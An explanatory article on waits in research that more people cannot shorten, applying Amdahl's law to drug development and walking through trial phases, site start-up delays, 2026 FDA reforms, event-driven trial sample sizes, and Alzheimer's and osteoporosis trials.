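# Irreducible serial time in clinical trials, organism growth, aging research and materials testing

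## Why can some waiting not be shortened by more people or more thought?

Serial time is the time a piece of work spends in steps that must follow one another, so adding workers or running experiments in parallel does not shorten it. Such steps are common in medicine, biology and materials engineering. A company that wants to know whether a pill prevents hip fractures has to wait until some participants in its study break a hip. A plant breeder has to wait for a crop to set seed before sowing the next generation. An engineer who guarantees a water pipe for fifty years cannot test one for that long first, and has to estimate its lifetime another way. Some of these waits come from the thing under study, and more money does not shorten them. Others come from how people organize research, and it can be hard for people working on a project to tell which kind they face.

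### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from starting an experiment to having its result. Throughput is the number of experiments that a laboratory or field finishes per unit of time. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book on managing software projects, gives the example that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Nine women can have nine children in nine months, an average throughput of one child a month, but the latency is still nine months.

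The same thing happens in laboratories, where it is easier to miss. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated chemistry system that ran 16 samples in parallel and finished 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at an estimated half a day each, those experiments would have taken 344 days, about forty times as long. But if the system ran full batches around the clock, it completed 43 batches at about four and a half hours each, which is close to a chemist's half day. Nearly all of the gain came from running samples in parallel and working through the night. A chemist who needed each result before choosing the next experiment would have worked only two or three times as fast with the system.

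Computer engineers have the longest record of this difference. TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency* reports a rule from David Cheriton of Stanford that several low-capacity network links side by side make one high-capacity link, but no amount of money turns slow-responding links into a quick one. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years. Bandwidth, the throughput of data, improved by 120 to 2,200 times, but latency improved by only 4 to 20 times. Latency was much harder to improve, even for an industry that was trying to improve both.

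### Amdahl's law

The usual way of working out what a fixed step costs also comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against building computers out of many processors that work at once. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, and these seemed to have to run in order. Even if a specialized machine cut that share by half or a little more, the housekeeping would hold the whole computer to five to seven times its sequential speed. Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Later writers turned the argument into a formula, which Saylor Academy gives in its standard form:

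speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that someone can speed up, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one, which is the unchanged part, 1 − p, plus the shortened part, p/s.

A ten-year project might spend eight years on planning, laboratory work and analysis and two on waiting, so that p is 0.8. If the work goes twice as fast, the project takes six years. At ten times the speed it takes 2.8 years, and at a hundred times just under 2.1. Even if the work took no time at all, the two years of waiting would remain, so the project could become at most five times as fast. The results are the same whether s comes from more staff, faster machines or better thinking. Beyond a certain point, only shortening the wait is worthwhile. Cutting it from two years to one would raise the maximum speedup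 from five times to ten.

Hebenstreit and colleagues use the same sum to examine how much AI might speed up biomedical research. They divide the compressible time by an acceleration factor and add the non-compressible time. Their example is a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of desk work, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up and three months of biology that they could not. Doing the desk work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster shortens the project from 36 months to 3.6, and the biology's share of the total rises from 8% to 83%. The three months are an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on them. Work on living animals usually has a larger non-compressible share, and Hebenstreit and colleagues expect it to gain less.

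A well-known objection to Amdahl's reasoning is that it holds the size of the job constant. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) points out that people given a bigger computer generally run a bigger problem. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 times. The measured speedups were 1,016 to 1,021 times, because the simulations grew along with the number of processors. Research can grow in the same way. Ten times as many clinics will not turn a five-year study into a six-month one, but they can run ten five-year studies at once, and the best of ten drugs is likely to be better than a single drug tested alone. The extra clinics increase throughput, but someone waiting for the answer about one particular drug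 waits as long as before.

### Five clocks and three causes of delay

In medicine, biology and engineering, most of the time that resists speeding up runs on one of five clocks.

In a study of heart attacks, most participants will not have one in any given year, so researchers must wait for enough attacks to accumulate across the group before they can tell a drug's effect from chance.

A drug that only slows a disease can show no benefit until the disease has worsened in untreated patients. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty notes that Alzheimer's disease develops over several decades when explaining why biology is slow.

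Some harms take years to appear. If a drug causes cancer eight years after the first dose, a six-month study will not record it.

Some experiments have to wait for organisms to grow or die. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in the best conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. A study of lifespan lasts as long as the animals live.

Cable insulation turns brittle and paint cracks in the sun over years or decades, but a manufacturer has to promise a service life long before that happens.

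Whether money can shorten a delay depends on whether the delay comes from the process itself, the size of the sample, or an institution. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, and the answers include all three. One researcher had to look at an effect three months after an intervention. The process sets that wait, and a thousand more participants would not shorten it. Another wrote that taking blood from 200 people needs a definite time, but that delay comes from the sample size, and more nurses and clinics would reduce it. Institutional delays include ethics approval, which takes 50 to 138 days on average, and peer review, the checking of a paper by other scientists before a journal prints it. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, nearly all of it queueing, since reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each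 round.

Waiting for events to accumulate is the clearest case of a wait that researchers can shorten by enrolling more people. If 2% of participants have a heart attack each year, a study of 1,000 people collects about 20 attacks a year and needs five years to reach 100. A study of 5,000 people gets there in about one. But if the drug needs two years to affect the arteries, the larger study will reach its hundredth event before the drug has had that effect, and it will still have to run for at least two years. A rough way to estimate how much time the process itself requires is to work out how long the study would take if every volunteer enrolled on the first day and every office replied within an hour.

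### The stages of drug testing

Drug development involves every kind of delay, and much of this subject's vocabulary comes from it. Developers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals to look for toxic effects and learn how a body absorbs and eliminates it. They need these results to choose a first dose for people. In the United States, the developer then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review the plan before human testing begins.

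Three phases of human trials usually follow, and the FDA's guide to clinical research, *Step 3*, gives their typical sizes and lengths. Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much of the drug people can tolerate. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients over several months to two years, to look for early signs of benefit and learn more about side effects. Phase 3 takes one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients, to establish whether the drug works. Because it is larger and longer, it is also more likely to catch rare or slow side effects. About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder get through phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred that start get through all three. The regulator then reviews the company's evidence before the drug can go on sale. Monitoring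 continues after approval, with phase 4 studies of several thousand patients to find what the earlier trials were too small or too short to detect.

The FDA's *E8(R1) General Considerations for Clinical Studies* (2022), the American edition of an international guideline, gives the main reason for running clinical studies one after another: the results of earlier studies should shape the plan of later ones. A company cannot sensibly enroll 3,000 patients before it knows the dose. More staff do not help, because the later study needs the earlier one's results. However, the same guideline calls the phases "a description and not a requirement" and allows them to overlap or merge, so some of the time between phases is due to habit and administration.

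Regulators can remove some of that time by changing their requirements, and in 2026 the FDA tried to. Some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and the FDA forecasts that submitting only the required data can save 6 to 12 months. In February, the agency's leaders also announced that new drugs would by default need one rigorous study instead of two, as The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported. If a company would have run its two pivotal trials (those on which the regulator bases its decision) at the same time, dropping one saves money and requires fewer volunteers but saves little time.

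### Control groups, randomization and endpoints

A trial needs a control group because many patients get better or worse regardless of treatment. The control group receives a placebo, the standard treatment or nothing, and the difference between the groups separates the drug's effect from the natural course of the disease and from patients' expectations. A randomized trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so doctors cannot steer healthier patients toward the new drug. Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, but it does not protect against later differences, for instance when more people drop out of one group than the other. Many trials are also blinded, so patients, and often their doctors, do not know who is getting which treatment.

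An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, describes it more strictly as a precisely defined variable, normally with the type of assessment, its timing and the tools specified in advance. Some endpoints directly record how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage or bone density, is a substitute that researchers expect to predict one of those outcomes.

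How long a trial takes can depend on its endpoint, so a wait is irreducible only for a given method of measurement. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group mentions a treatment for premature labor. It was approved because it delayed delivery, which can be measured at birth. Using this endpoint allowed an earlier decision but left open whether the children were healthier, which depends on their later development. The maker then had to study the infants' longer-term outcomes.

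Laboratory waits can disappear in a similar way. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells takes up to a week, partly because researchers first copy the DNA by growing it inside *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes. That division time limits only this method of copying DNA. McCarty suggests switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or copying genes without any organism, and estimates that either would save a day or two.

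More thought can therefore shorten some waits that more people can't, by finding something different to measure. But researchers need evidence that the new measurement predicts the original outcome, and the strongest evidence comes from studies that ran long enough to observe both. Some questions also specify a length of time. A scan in the first year may predict how many patients will be alive ten years after an operation, but observing the actual number takes ten years.

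## Where do the years go between discovery and approval of a drug?

Most of the time between the first research on a drug's target and the drug's approval passes before anyone tests the drug in people. For each of the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, used publication counts to estimate when research began on the drug's target, the molecule it acts on. Papers on a new target usually appear slowly at first, then multiply exponentially, then level off. McNamee and colleagues dated the start of research to the point where publication was accelerating most, and treated a target as established once the exponential growth ended.

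The targets of 102 drugs fitted this pattern, with a median starting year of 1974. Counting from the starting year, the median time was 25 years for the target to become established, 28 years for the drug to enter its first human trial and 36 years for the FDA to approve it. Getting from first trial to approval took about 8 of those years, with a range of 4 to 20.

The 36-year figure depends on an early starting point. For ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, the publication count starts in 1976, around the time of early genetic studies of the disease, although researchers discovered the protein it acts on in the mid-1980s. McNamee and colleagues compare their work with that of Eder and colleagues, who started from the paper that identified the target or a promising compound and found a median of 22 years. Trials take up less than half of the total by either count.

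If the research before the first trial had taken no time at all, the 36 years would have shrunk to 8, a 4.5-fold speedup. Halving the length of the trials would have saved only four years. But the early research may not have had to take as long as it did, because much of it was work that more laboratories or better ideas can speed up. Starting trials sooner may not help. The FDA approved none of these drugs before its target was established, and drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years there, against 8.5 for the others. McNamee and colleagues warn that this does not prove that immature science causes failure. They studied only drugs that succeeded, so they could not count the early attempts that failed.

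### From first human test to approval

For a drug that already exists, only the later years matter. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, measured those years for 340 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2022. They counted from the company's application to begin human testing, called an Investigational New Drug application (IND), to its application for approval.

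The 144 drugs that used no expedited program took a median of 7.2 years, and the middle half took between 5.3 and 9.5. The 196 drugs that used at least one program took a median of 6.0 years. Accelerated approval, which lets a company apply based on a surrogate endpoint, had the shortest median, at 4.9 years. The median was 5.2 years for drugs with breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with the FDA and can allow approval on preliminary evidence. Fast track, which offers contact with the agency and review of the application in parts, had a median of 6.6 years, and chance could explain the difference between that and 7.2. Including the FDA's review, the medians were 8.3 years without a program and 7.0 with at least one.

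The 2.3-year gap between accelerated approval and no program compares different groups of drugs, so it does not measure how much time the program saved any one drug. The programs are for serious conditions, and 92 of the 196 drugs that used one treated cancer or blood diseases. Among drugs for heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol, those with an expedited program took longer, 7.5 years versus 5.4, but with only 22 drugs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Wong and colleagues also point out that these programs often leave unfinished questions for studies after approval, which postpones some of the work.

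More recent figures come from IQVIA, which sells trial services to drug makers and so benefits when they worry about delays. It put the median length of end-to-end clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, and reports that the enrollment period grew from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the gap between the end of one trial of a drug and the start of the next also grew by three months.

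The single-year jump of more than a year in the median is probably due in large part to which drugs happened to finish, since a program that ends in 2025 after ten years began around 2015. One such effect, according to the IQVIA Institute, is that cancer trials enrolled faster than before but also made up a larger share of the trials that completed enrollment, which canceled the gain. The 10-year figure also doesn't show that development has slowed since Wong and colleagues measured it, because the two sets of figures cover different drugs.

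### Inside a phase 3 trial

The timeline of a single trial helps show what fills those years. In *Protocol Design and Performance Benchmarks by Phase*, Getz, Smith and Kravet (2022) collected dates for 187 trials, all finished before the pandemic, from 20 drug companies and the contractors that run trials for them. The companies chose which trials to submit, and Getz and colleagues left out adaptive designs and master protocols. The average phase 3 trial enrolled 589 people at 82 sites in about 14 countries.

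| Average days | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: final protocol to first participant's first visit | 125 | 130 | 166 |
| Enrollment: first to last participant's first visit | 309 | 439 | 508 |
| Last participant's first visit to the last visit of all | 172 | 316 | 462 |
| Close-out: last visit to locked database | 58 | 65 | 57 |
| Whole trial | 641 | 1,028 | 1,328 |
| Locked database to clinical report | 170 | 169 | 148 |

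The protocol is the trial's written plan. Once the database is locked, nobody can change the data, and the analysis can begin. Each row is a separate average, so the parts do not add up exactly to the total. For phase 3, they add up to 1,192 days, while the total is 1,328.

Only the 462 days between the last participant's entry and the last visit are clearly needed for treatment and observation. If start-up, enrollment and close-out took no time, the trial would last 462 days instead of 1,328, making it about 2.9 times as fast. Dividing the sum of the parts by 462 instead gives 2.6 times. Phase 2 and 3 cancer trials could become at most 2.4 times as fast, because 659 of their 1,599 days fell after the last participant entered. The limit for trials in other diseases is 3.2 times.

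A 2.9-fold speedup is too high an estimate for some trials, because participants who enter early are already under observation while others are still enrolling. With steady enrollment over 508 days, the average participant has been in the trial for about 254 days when the last one joins. If a trial has to run until a set number of heart attacks or deaths has occurred, it would still need those 254 days of observation per person even if everyone joined on the first day. The trial would then last around 716 days, and the speedup would be just under 1.9-fold. This adjustment does not apply to a trial that measures everyone's blood pressure after a fixed period.

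The same subtraction for all three phases gives 2.6 years after the last entry, out of a combined average length of 8.2 years. The 8.2 years exclude the gaps between trials, yet they exceed the 7.2-year median that Wong and colleagues found. A few very long trials could have pulled the average above the median, and the drugs were different, but companies often overlapping or skipping phases would also produce this difference.

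### Delays that institutions cause

Most of the time it takes to start a trial at a hospital goes to institutional steps. Before the hospital can enroll anyone, an ethics board has to approve the trial there, the hospital and the company have to sign a contract, and staff have to complete the paperwork for shipping the drug. In *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (2021), Goyal, Schibler and colleagues timed these steps at sites in nine large cardiovascular trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The median site enrolled its first participant 255 days after receiving the final protocol. Ethics approval and the related paperwork took 132 days, and the contract took 143. Institutions can work on both at once, but many finish one before starting the other to avoid wasting effort. Once a site had permission to enroll, it typically needed another 66 days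 to find its first participant.

The fastest tenth of sites in each trial took 106 days. They followed the same protocols as the slower sites, so the science did not require the other 149 days. Using a central ethics board, which reviews a trial once for many hospitals, seems to account for part of the difference. Sites that used one took a median of 199 days, against 287 for sites with a local board. Later trials were faster overall and used central boards more often, but the gap was just as clear among them alone, at 196 days against 305. Sites were not assigned to a type of board, so some of the gap may come from differences between the hospitals that chose each type.

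Slow start-up also lengthens enrollment. The 166 days that Getz and colleagues report end when the first participant enters at any site, but the median site took 255 days to enroll its own first participant. A trial with 82 sites can therefore be well into its enrollment period while many of them are still negotiating contracts. By the phase 3 averages, each site enrolls about seven people in nearly 17 months, or one every ten weeks. More sites would shorten enrollment, but each new one has to go through start-up first. Enrollment takes even longer for rare diseases because there are fewer patients to find. Phase 2 and 3 trials for them took 603 days to enroll, against 444 for other trials, although they enrolled about half as many people.

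Cutting paperwork alone would speed up trials only modestly. Without start-up and close-out, the average phase 3 trial would be about 1.2 times as fast if enrollment stayed the same.

The gaps between trials are harder to classify. Part of each gap is unavoidable because each trial's plan depends on the previous trial's results, but a company may also be waiting for a budget meeting or an available team. An article in Applied Clinical Trials attributes much of the delay to late decisions and poorly matched resources, and suggests using AI to prepare the next trial earlier. IQVIA has a commercial interest here because it sells help with these problems, but the explanation is plausible.

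### What the 2026 reforms promised, and what they have saved

In 2025 and 2026 the US government tried to shorten nearly every institutional part of this process. So far, only the FDA review reform has yielded approvals that researchers can use to estimate the time saved.

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced a voucher program to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities. Staff reviewed parts of an application as they arrived, and a council of senior officials then discussed the recommendation. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 22 drugs had received vouchers by November 2026 and that the FDA had approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have.

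The time a voucher saves depends on which review it replaces. Priority review, an older program, already aims to finish in six months, so a drug that qualified for it would gain only four or five months from a voucher. In *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), the health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch similarly objects that many of the drugs might have qualified for other routes, so the practical benefit may have been small while the risk of political influence was serious. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, warned that compressed reviews put consumers at risk.

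The program may also be over. Reuters reported on November 12 that the FDA had shelved it, and nobody has received a voucher since Makary left in May. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, says the pilot continues and that the agency is refining it. Even a lasting cut of eight months would remove only about 8% of the 8.3 years that a drug without an expedited program takes from IND to approval.

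The FDA's move to one pivotal trial by default will change less than the announcement suggested. The Independent reported that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years had already won approval on a single study. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, expects the change to matter mainly for common diseases, because the agency already accepted one trial for cancers and rare diseases. The FDA was also more cautious in the draft guidance that followed in June, which sets out when a company may be able to rely on one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence.

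The second trial reduced the risk of approving a useless drug by chance. If such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, it has about a 0.06% chance of passing two independent ones. The confirmatory evidence now has to provide that protection, and how much it provides will differ from drug to drug.

Real-time reporting of trial data is meant to shorten close-out and the gaps between phases. Normally hospitals send data to the company, which checks and analyzes them before the FDA sees anything. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that would send it agreed safety and effectiveness signals while still running: an AstraZeneca phase 2 trial in a type of lymphoma and an early Amgen trial in lung cancer. The agency hopes eventually to run one continuous trial with little or no pause between phases. Its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told reporters the plan could save "months,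 if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

The averages from Getz and colleagues give a rough check on that. Closing the database and writing the report take about 206 days after a phase 3 trial, and 668 days, or 1.8 years, over all three phases. A saving of more than a year is therefore possible, but only if the data can be checked and analyzed in almost no time and companies now wait for each final report before they start the next trial.

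Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, doubt that slow data are the main problem. They advise drug companies on dealing with the FDA and have seen raw data mislead people until someone corrected the errors. They also argue that repeatedly checking results raises the chance of a false positive, and ask how the FDA could discuss a signal with a company that is supposed to stay blinded.

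The FDA has so far established that it received signals from the AstraZeneca trial and could validate them. That shows the system can work, but not that it saves time. The agency planned to choose participants for a wider pilot in August. In July, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that companies and academics were still asking for specific goals and metrics. Without those, it will be hard to tell whether the pilot saved time.

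The broadest reform is Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS launched on June 22, 2026 to bring early trials back to the United States. Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, while China completes them in nine months. The American figure is consistent with the 641-day average in the table, where enrollment takes longer than nine months. Mikhail attributes the delay to over-cautious companies that submit too much data before the trial, and to ethics review, contracts and enrollment after the FDA has let it go ahead.

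Officials say the reforms will save 6 to 12 months, but they apply that figure to different things. The FDA ties it to trimming manufacturing data, which would save time before phase 1. HHS wrote that clearer expectations could take 6 to 12 months off early trial timelines. According to Fierce Biotech, acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas said the agency's efforts as a whole were meant to shorten phase 1 by that much. None of these figures is a measurement, and because all three may describe the same saving, it would be wrong to add them together.

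The main experiment in the program is the Expedited IND Pilot. Companies work with an experienced research institution to prepare their application, and the FDA reviews each part as it is ready. Ethics review and the opening of trial sites happen at the same time where possible. Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* puts the average wait between a company's first formal meeting with the FDA about an IND and its final submission at more than a year, so there is time to save. But the FDA announced the final design only in September and took applications until October 30. In November, RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reported Diamantas's account of public interest in the pilot, which is not yet evidence of faster trials.

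When the pilot's results arrive, the time saved will depend on where measurement starts. Wong and colleagues measure development time from the IND, so if the pilot cuts a year from preparing that application, their figure will not change. A year saved on ethics review, contracts or phase 1 enrollment would shorten it, provided the company did not then lose the time waiting to start phase 2.

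## Can more patients or a stronger drug shorten a trial?

Many trials of drugs for heart disease, cancer and bone loss are event-driven. They end when a set number of participants have had a heart attack, died or broken a bone, however long that takes. Enrolling more patients makes these events add up faster, and a stronger drug reduces the number of events needed. A formula from the statistician David Schoenfeld gives that number.

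The formula measures a drug's strength by its hazard ratio (HR), the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that treated people have events at four-fifths of the usual rate. For two groups of equal size:

events needed = 4(z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² / (ln HR)²

α is the chance that a trial of a useless drug will show a difference in either direction, and β is the chance that the trial will miss a real effect of the planned size. Trials usually set α at 5% and often set β at 10%, which gives them 90% power. The two z values are the points on a standard bell curve with α/2 and β of the area above them, here 1.96 and 1.28, and ln HR is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. The top of the fraction is then about 42, so a trial needs about 844 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 but only about 88 to detect a hazard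 ratio of 0.5.

The formula includes neither the number of participants nor the length of the trial. The practical advantage, according to Zhang and Hattori (2026) in *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events*, is that the trial keeps its power even if planners misjudge how often events happen, though it may run longer than expected.

### From events to years

To estimate how long a trial will take, planners need to know how often events happen. Suppose 2% of the control group has an event each year and everyone enrolls on the first day. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, the two groups together average 1.8% a year, so 844 events take about 47,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year.

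| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Person-years | Time with 10,000 people | Time with 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 844 | 46,900 | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| 0.65 | 227 | 13,800 | 1.4 years | 7 weeks |
| 0.5 | 88 | 5,900 | 7 months | 3 weeks |

In this range, spending more can shorten a trial a great deal, but 100,000 people cannot all enroll on the first day. In 2009 Merck enrolled about 15,200 women in ten months at 387 centers for an osteoporosis trial, which is fast. At the same pace per center, enrolling 100,000 people in ten months would take about 2,500 centers, and the trial in the first row would last nearly 11 months instead of six.

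Planners can also get enough events from fewer patients by enrolling sicker ones or counting more kinds of event. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) gives the example of a heart failure trial that counts any death or hospitalization. With a hazard ratio of about 0.85, the trial needs 1,548 events for 90% power. About 54% of patients would have an event during follow-up, so around 2,900 patients are enough.

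Counting every hospitalization, instead of only each patient's first, adds more events. However, some patients go to the hospital far more often than others, so repeat events carry less information. Zhang and Hattori give a formula to correct for this. If patients average one hospitalization a year, the variance of their individual rates is 0.5 and follow-up lasts two years, the trial needs twice as many events as it would if all patients had the same rate. Planners rarely know that variance in advance, so Zhang and Hattori propose estimating the uncertainty from the combined data during the trial, without revealing who got the drug, and stopping once the uncertainty is small enough.

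### When the benefit starts late

Schoenfeld's formula assumes that the hazard ratio is constant throughout the trial. Suppose the drug in the first row of the table does nothing for a year. A trial of 100,000 people would reach 844 events in about five months, but the events would be split almost evenly between the groups, and the investigators would probably conclude that the drug doesn't work.

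In cancer immunotherapy trials, the survival curves of the treated and control groups often separate late, though not always, according to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*. Ipilimumab, a melanoma drug, blocks a molecule that restrains the immune system's T cells, which then have to multiply and attack the tumor. *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology* (Chen, 2013) describes a trial in which the curves did not separate for about four months. In one lung cancer trial, patients on chemotherapy did better at first than those on the immunotherapy nivolumab, according to *Assessment of Treatment Effects and Long-term Benefits in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Trials*.

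Chen simulated a delayed drug effect in a trial of 680 patients that ends after 512 deaths. With a hazard ratio of 0.75 from the start, the trial had 90% power. When the drug did nothing for the first three months, power fell to 70%. The chance of stopping halfway because the drug was clearly working fell from 25% to 6%, while the chance of wrongly abandoning it rose from 1% to 8%.

Adding patients can restore some of the power lost to a delayed effect. *Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which planners simulate the trial with a realistic lag, then add patients or follow-up until the power is back to 90%. In *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies*, Jiménez, Stalbovskaya and Jones (2018) calculated how many patients a 25-month trial would need in a cancer that kills half of control patients within six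 months. Without a lag, the trial needed 330 patients. With a five-month lag it needed 1,777, because about 44% of control patients would die before the drug could make any difference. A test that gives later deaths more weight reduced the number to 917, but if the drug worked immediately, that test would need 472 patients instead of 330. These larger trials work because they run for 25 months, well past the lag. A trial that stopped at four months would end before the drug had any effect, so it could not detect a benefit with any number of patients.

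The lag seems to come from the biology. *In silico cancer immunotherapy trials uncover the consequences of therapy-specific response patterns* (Creemers, Ankan and colleagues, 2023) describes three mathematical models of tumors and immune cells. All three produced survival curves that separated late, although none had a delay in survival written into it. The team fitted the models to real trials whose curves had that shape, so this is only modest support.

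Immunotherapy can also lengthen a trial because some patients survive so long that they are effectively cured and never add to the count of deaths. In Chen's simulations, long-term survival in 10% of one group and 18% of the other lengthened the trial from 48 months to 55, even though the overall hazard ratio was still 0.75.

*Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in adults aged 75* cites an analysis of eight trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, in 65,383 adults. It took 2.5 years of treatment to prevent one major cardiovascular event per 100 people. This could reflect a low event rate rather than a lag before the drug works. If 2% of untreated people have an event each year and the drug prevents a fifth of those events from the first day, it prevents 0.4 events per 100 people a year, or one every 2.5 years. A larger trial would detect that benefit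 sooner.

The proportion of events prevented seems to grow with time, which is better evidence of a lag. Trials of two to five years have found about 22% fewer events for each millimole per liter reduction in LDL cholesterol, and *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial* describes a recent analysis in which the benefit increased steadily with longer treatment. If the reduction in events were only 11% in the first year, a trial confined to that year would need about 3,100 events instead of 680. A sponsor could recruit enough people for that, but the trial would measure only the first year's benefit of statins, which people take for decades.

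### When the disease is slow

Alzheimer's trials usually measure how far patients decline over a fixed period instead of counting events. Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Its main trial, summarized in *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer’s Disease*, followed 1,795 people with early disease for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, those on placebo worsened by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21, which is 27% less. The trial of a similar antibody, donanemab, lasted 76 weeks and had 1,736 participants, according to *Amyloid-beta antibody treatment in Alzheimer’s disease*.

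Eisai, which makes lecanemab, reported a statistically significant difference between the groups at six months, well before the 18-month trial ended. But if patients decline at a steady rate, a 27% slowing amounts to only about 0.15 points by six months, and the smallest change the scale can record in one patient is half a point. Doctors still argue about whether even the 0.45-point difference at 18 months is enough to matter. More participants would have made the six-month estimate more precise, but would not have made the difference larger or shown whether it would keep growing.

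An early measurement can also mislead. Lecanemab's phase 2 trial missed its main goal at 12 months. Over 18 months, cognition declined more slowly at higher doses on two measures. However, *Immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* reports that the scale later used in phase 3 showed a significant benefit at 12 months but not at 18.

Prevention trials take longer still because participants start without symptoms. A donanemab trial had finished recruiting its 2,196 participants, who had amyloid in the brain but no symptoms, and was still running when *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* came out in January 2026.

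### Osteoporosis: when the events are too rare

Osteoporosis drugs have neither problem to the same degree, but their trials are still long because fractures are uncommon. According to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, a typical phase 3 trial of these drugs follows 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and costs more than $500 million.

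Merck's trial of odanacatib shows where such numbers come from. To detect a 35% reduction in hip fractures, Merck planned to wait for 237 fractures, close to the 227 that Schoenfeld's formula gives. For safety and ethical reasons, the trial excluded most of the women at the highest risk, and only about 0.5% of the placebo group broke a hip each year. At that rate, a trial of 16,000 women, slightly fewer than the 16,713 Merck enrolled, would take about 3.6 years to reach 237 hip fractures if the drug reduced them by 35%.

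Odanacatib was stronger than Merck had planned for and cut hip fractures by nearly half. At the trial's first scheduled check, after 158 hip fractures, an independent committee recommended stopping. At the trial's eventual hazard ratio of 0.53, about 104 fractures would have been enough, and the same women would have had that many in under two years. But Merck didn't know the drug's effect in advance, and by the time the trial stopped, the typical participant had been in it for about three years. A stronger drug shortens a trial only if the sponsor is confident enough to plan a small one or checks the results early. Merck eventually abandoned odanacatib because it raised the risk of stroke.

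Long trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, uses osteoporosis to dispute a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better-designed drugs will make trials much faster. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drug effects in these rats predict effects in people so well that about 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 58% for all diseases. The market is also large, since more than 10 million Americans have osteoporosis. Yet Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, notes that no drug with a new mechanism has reached the global market since romosozumab, which the FDA approved in 2019.

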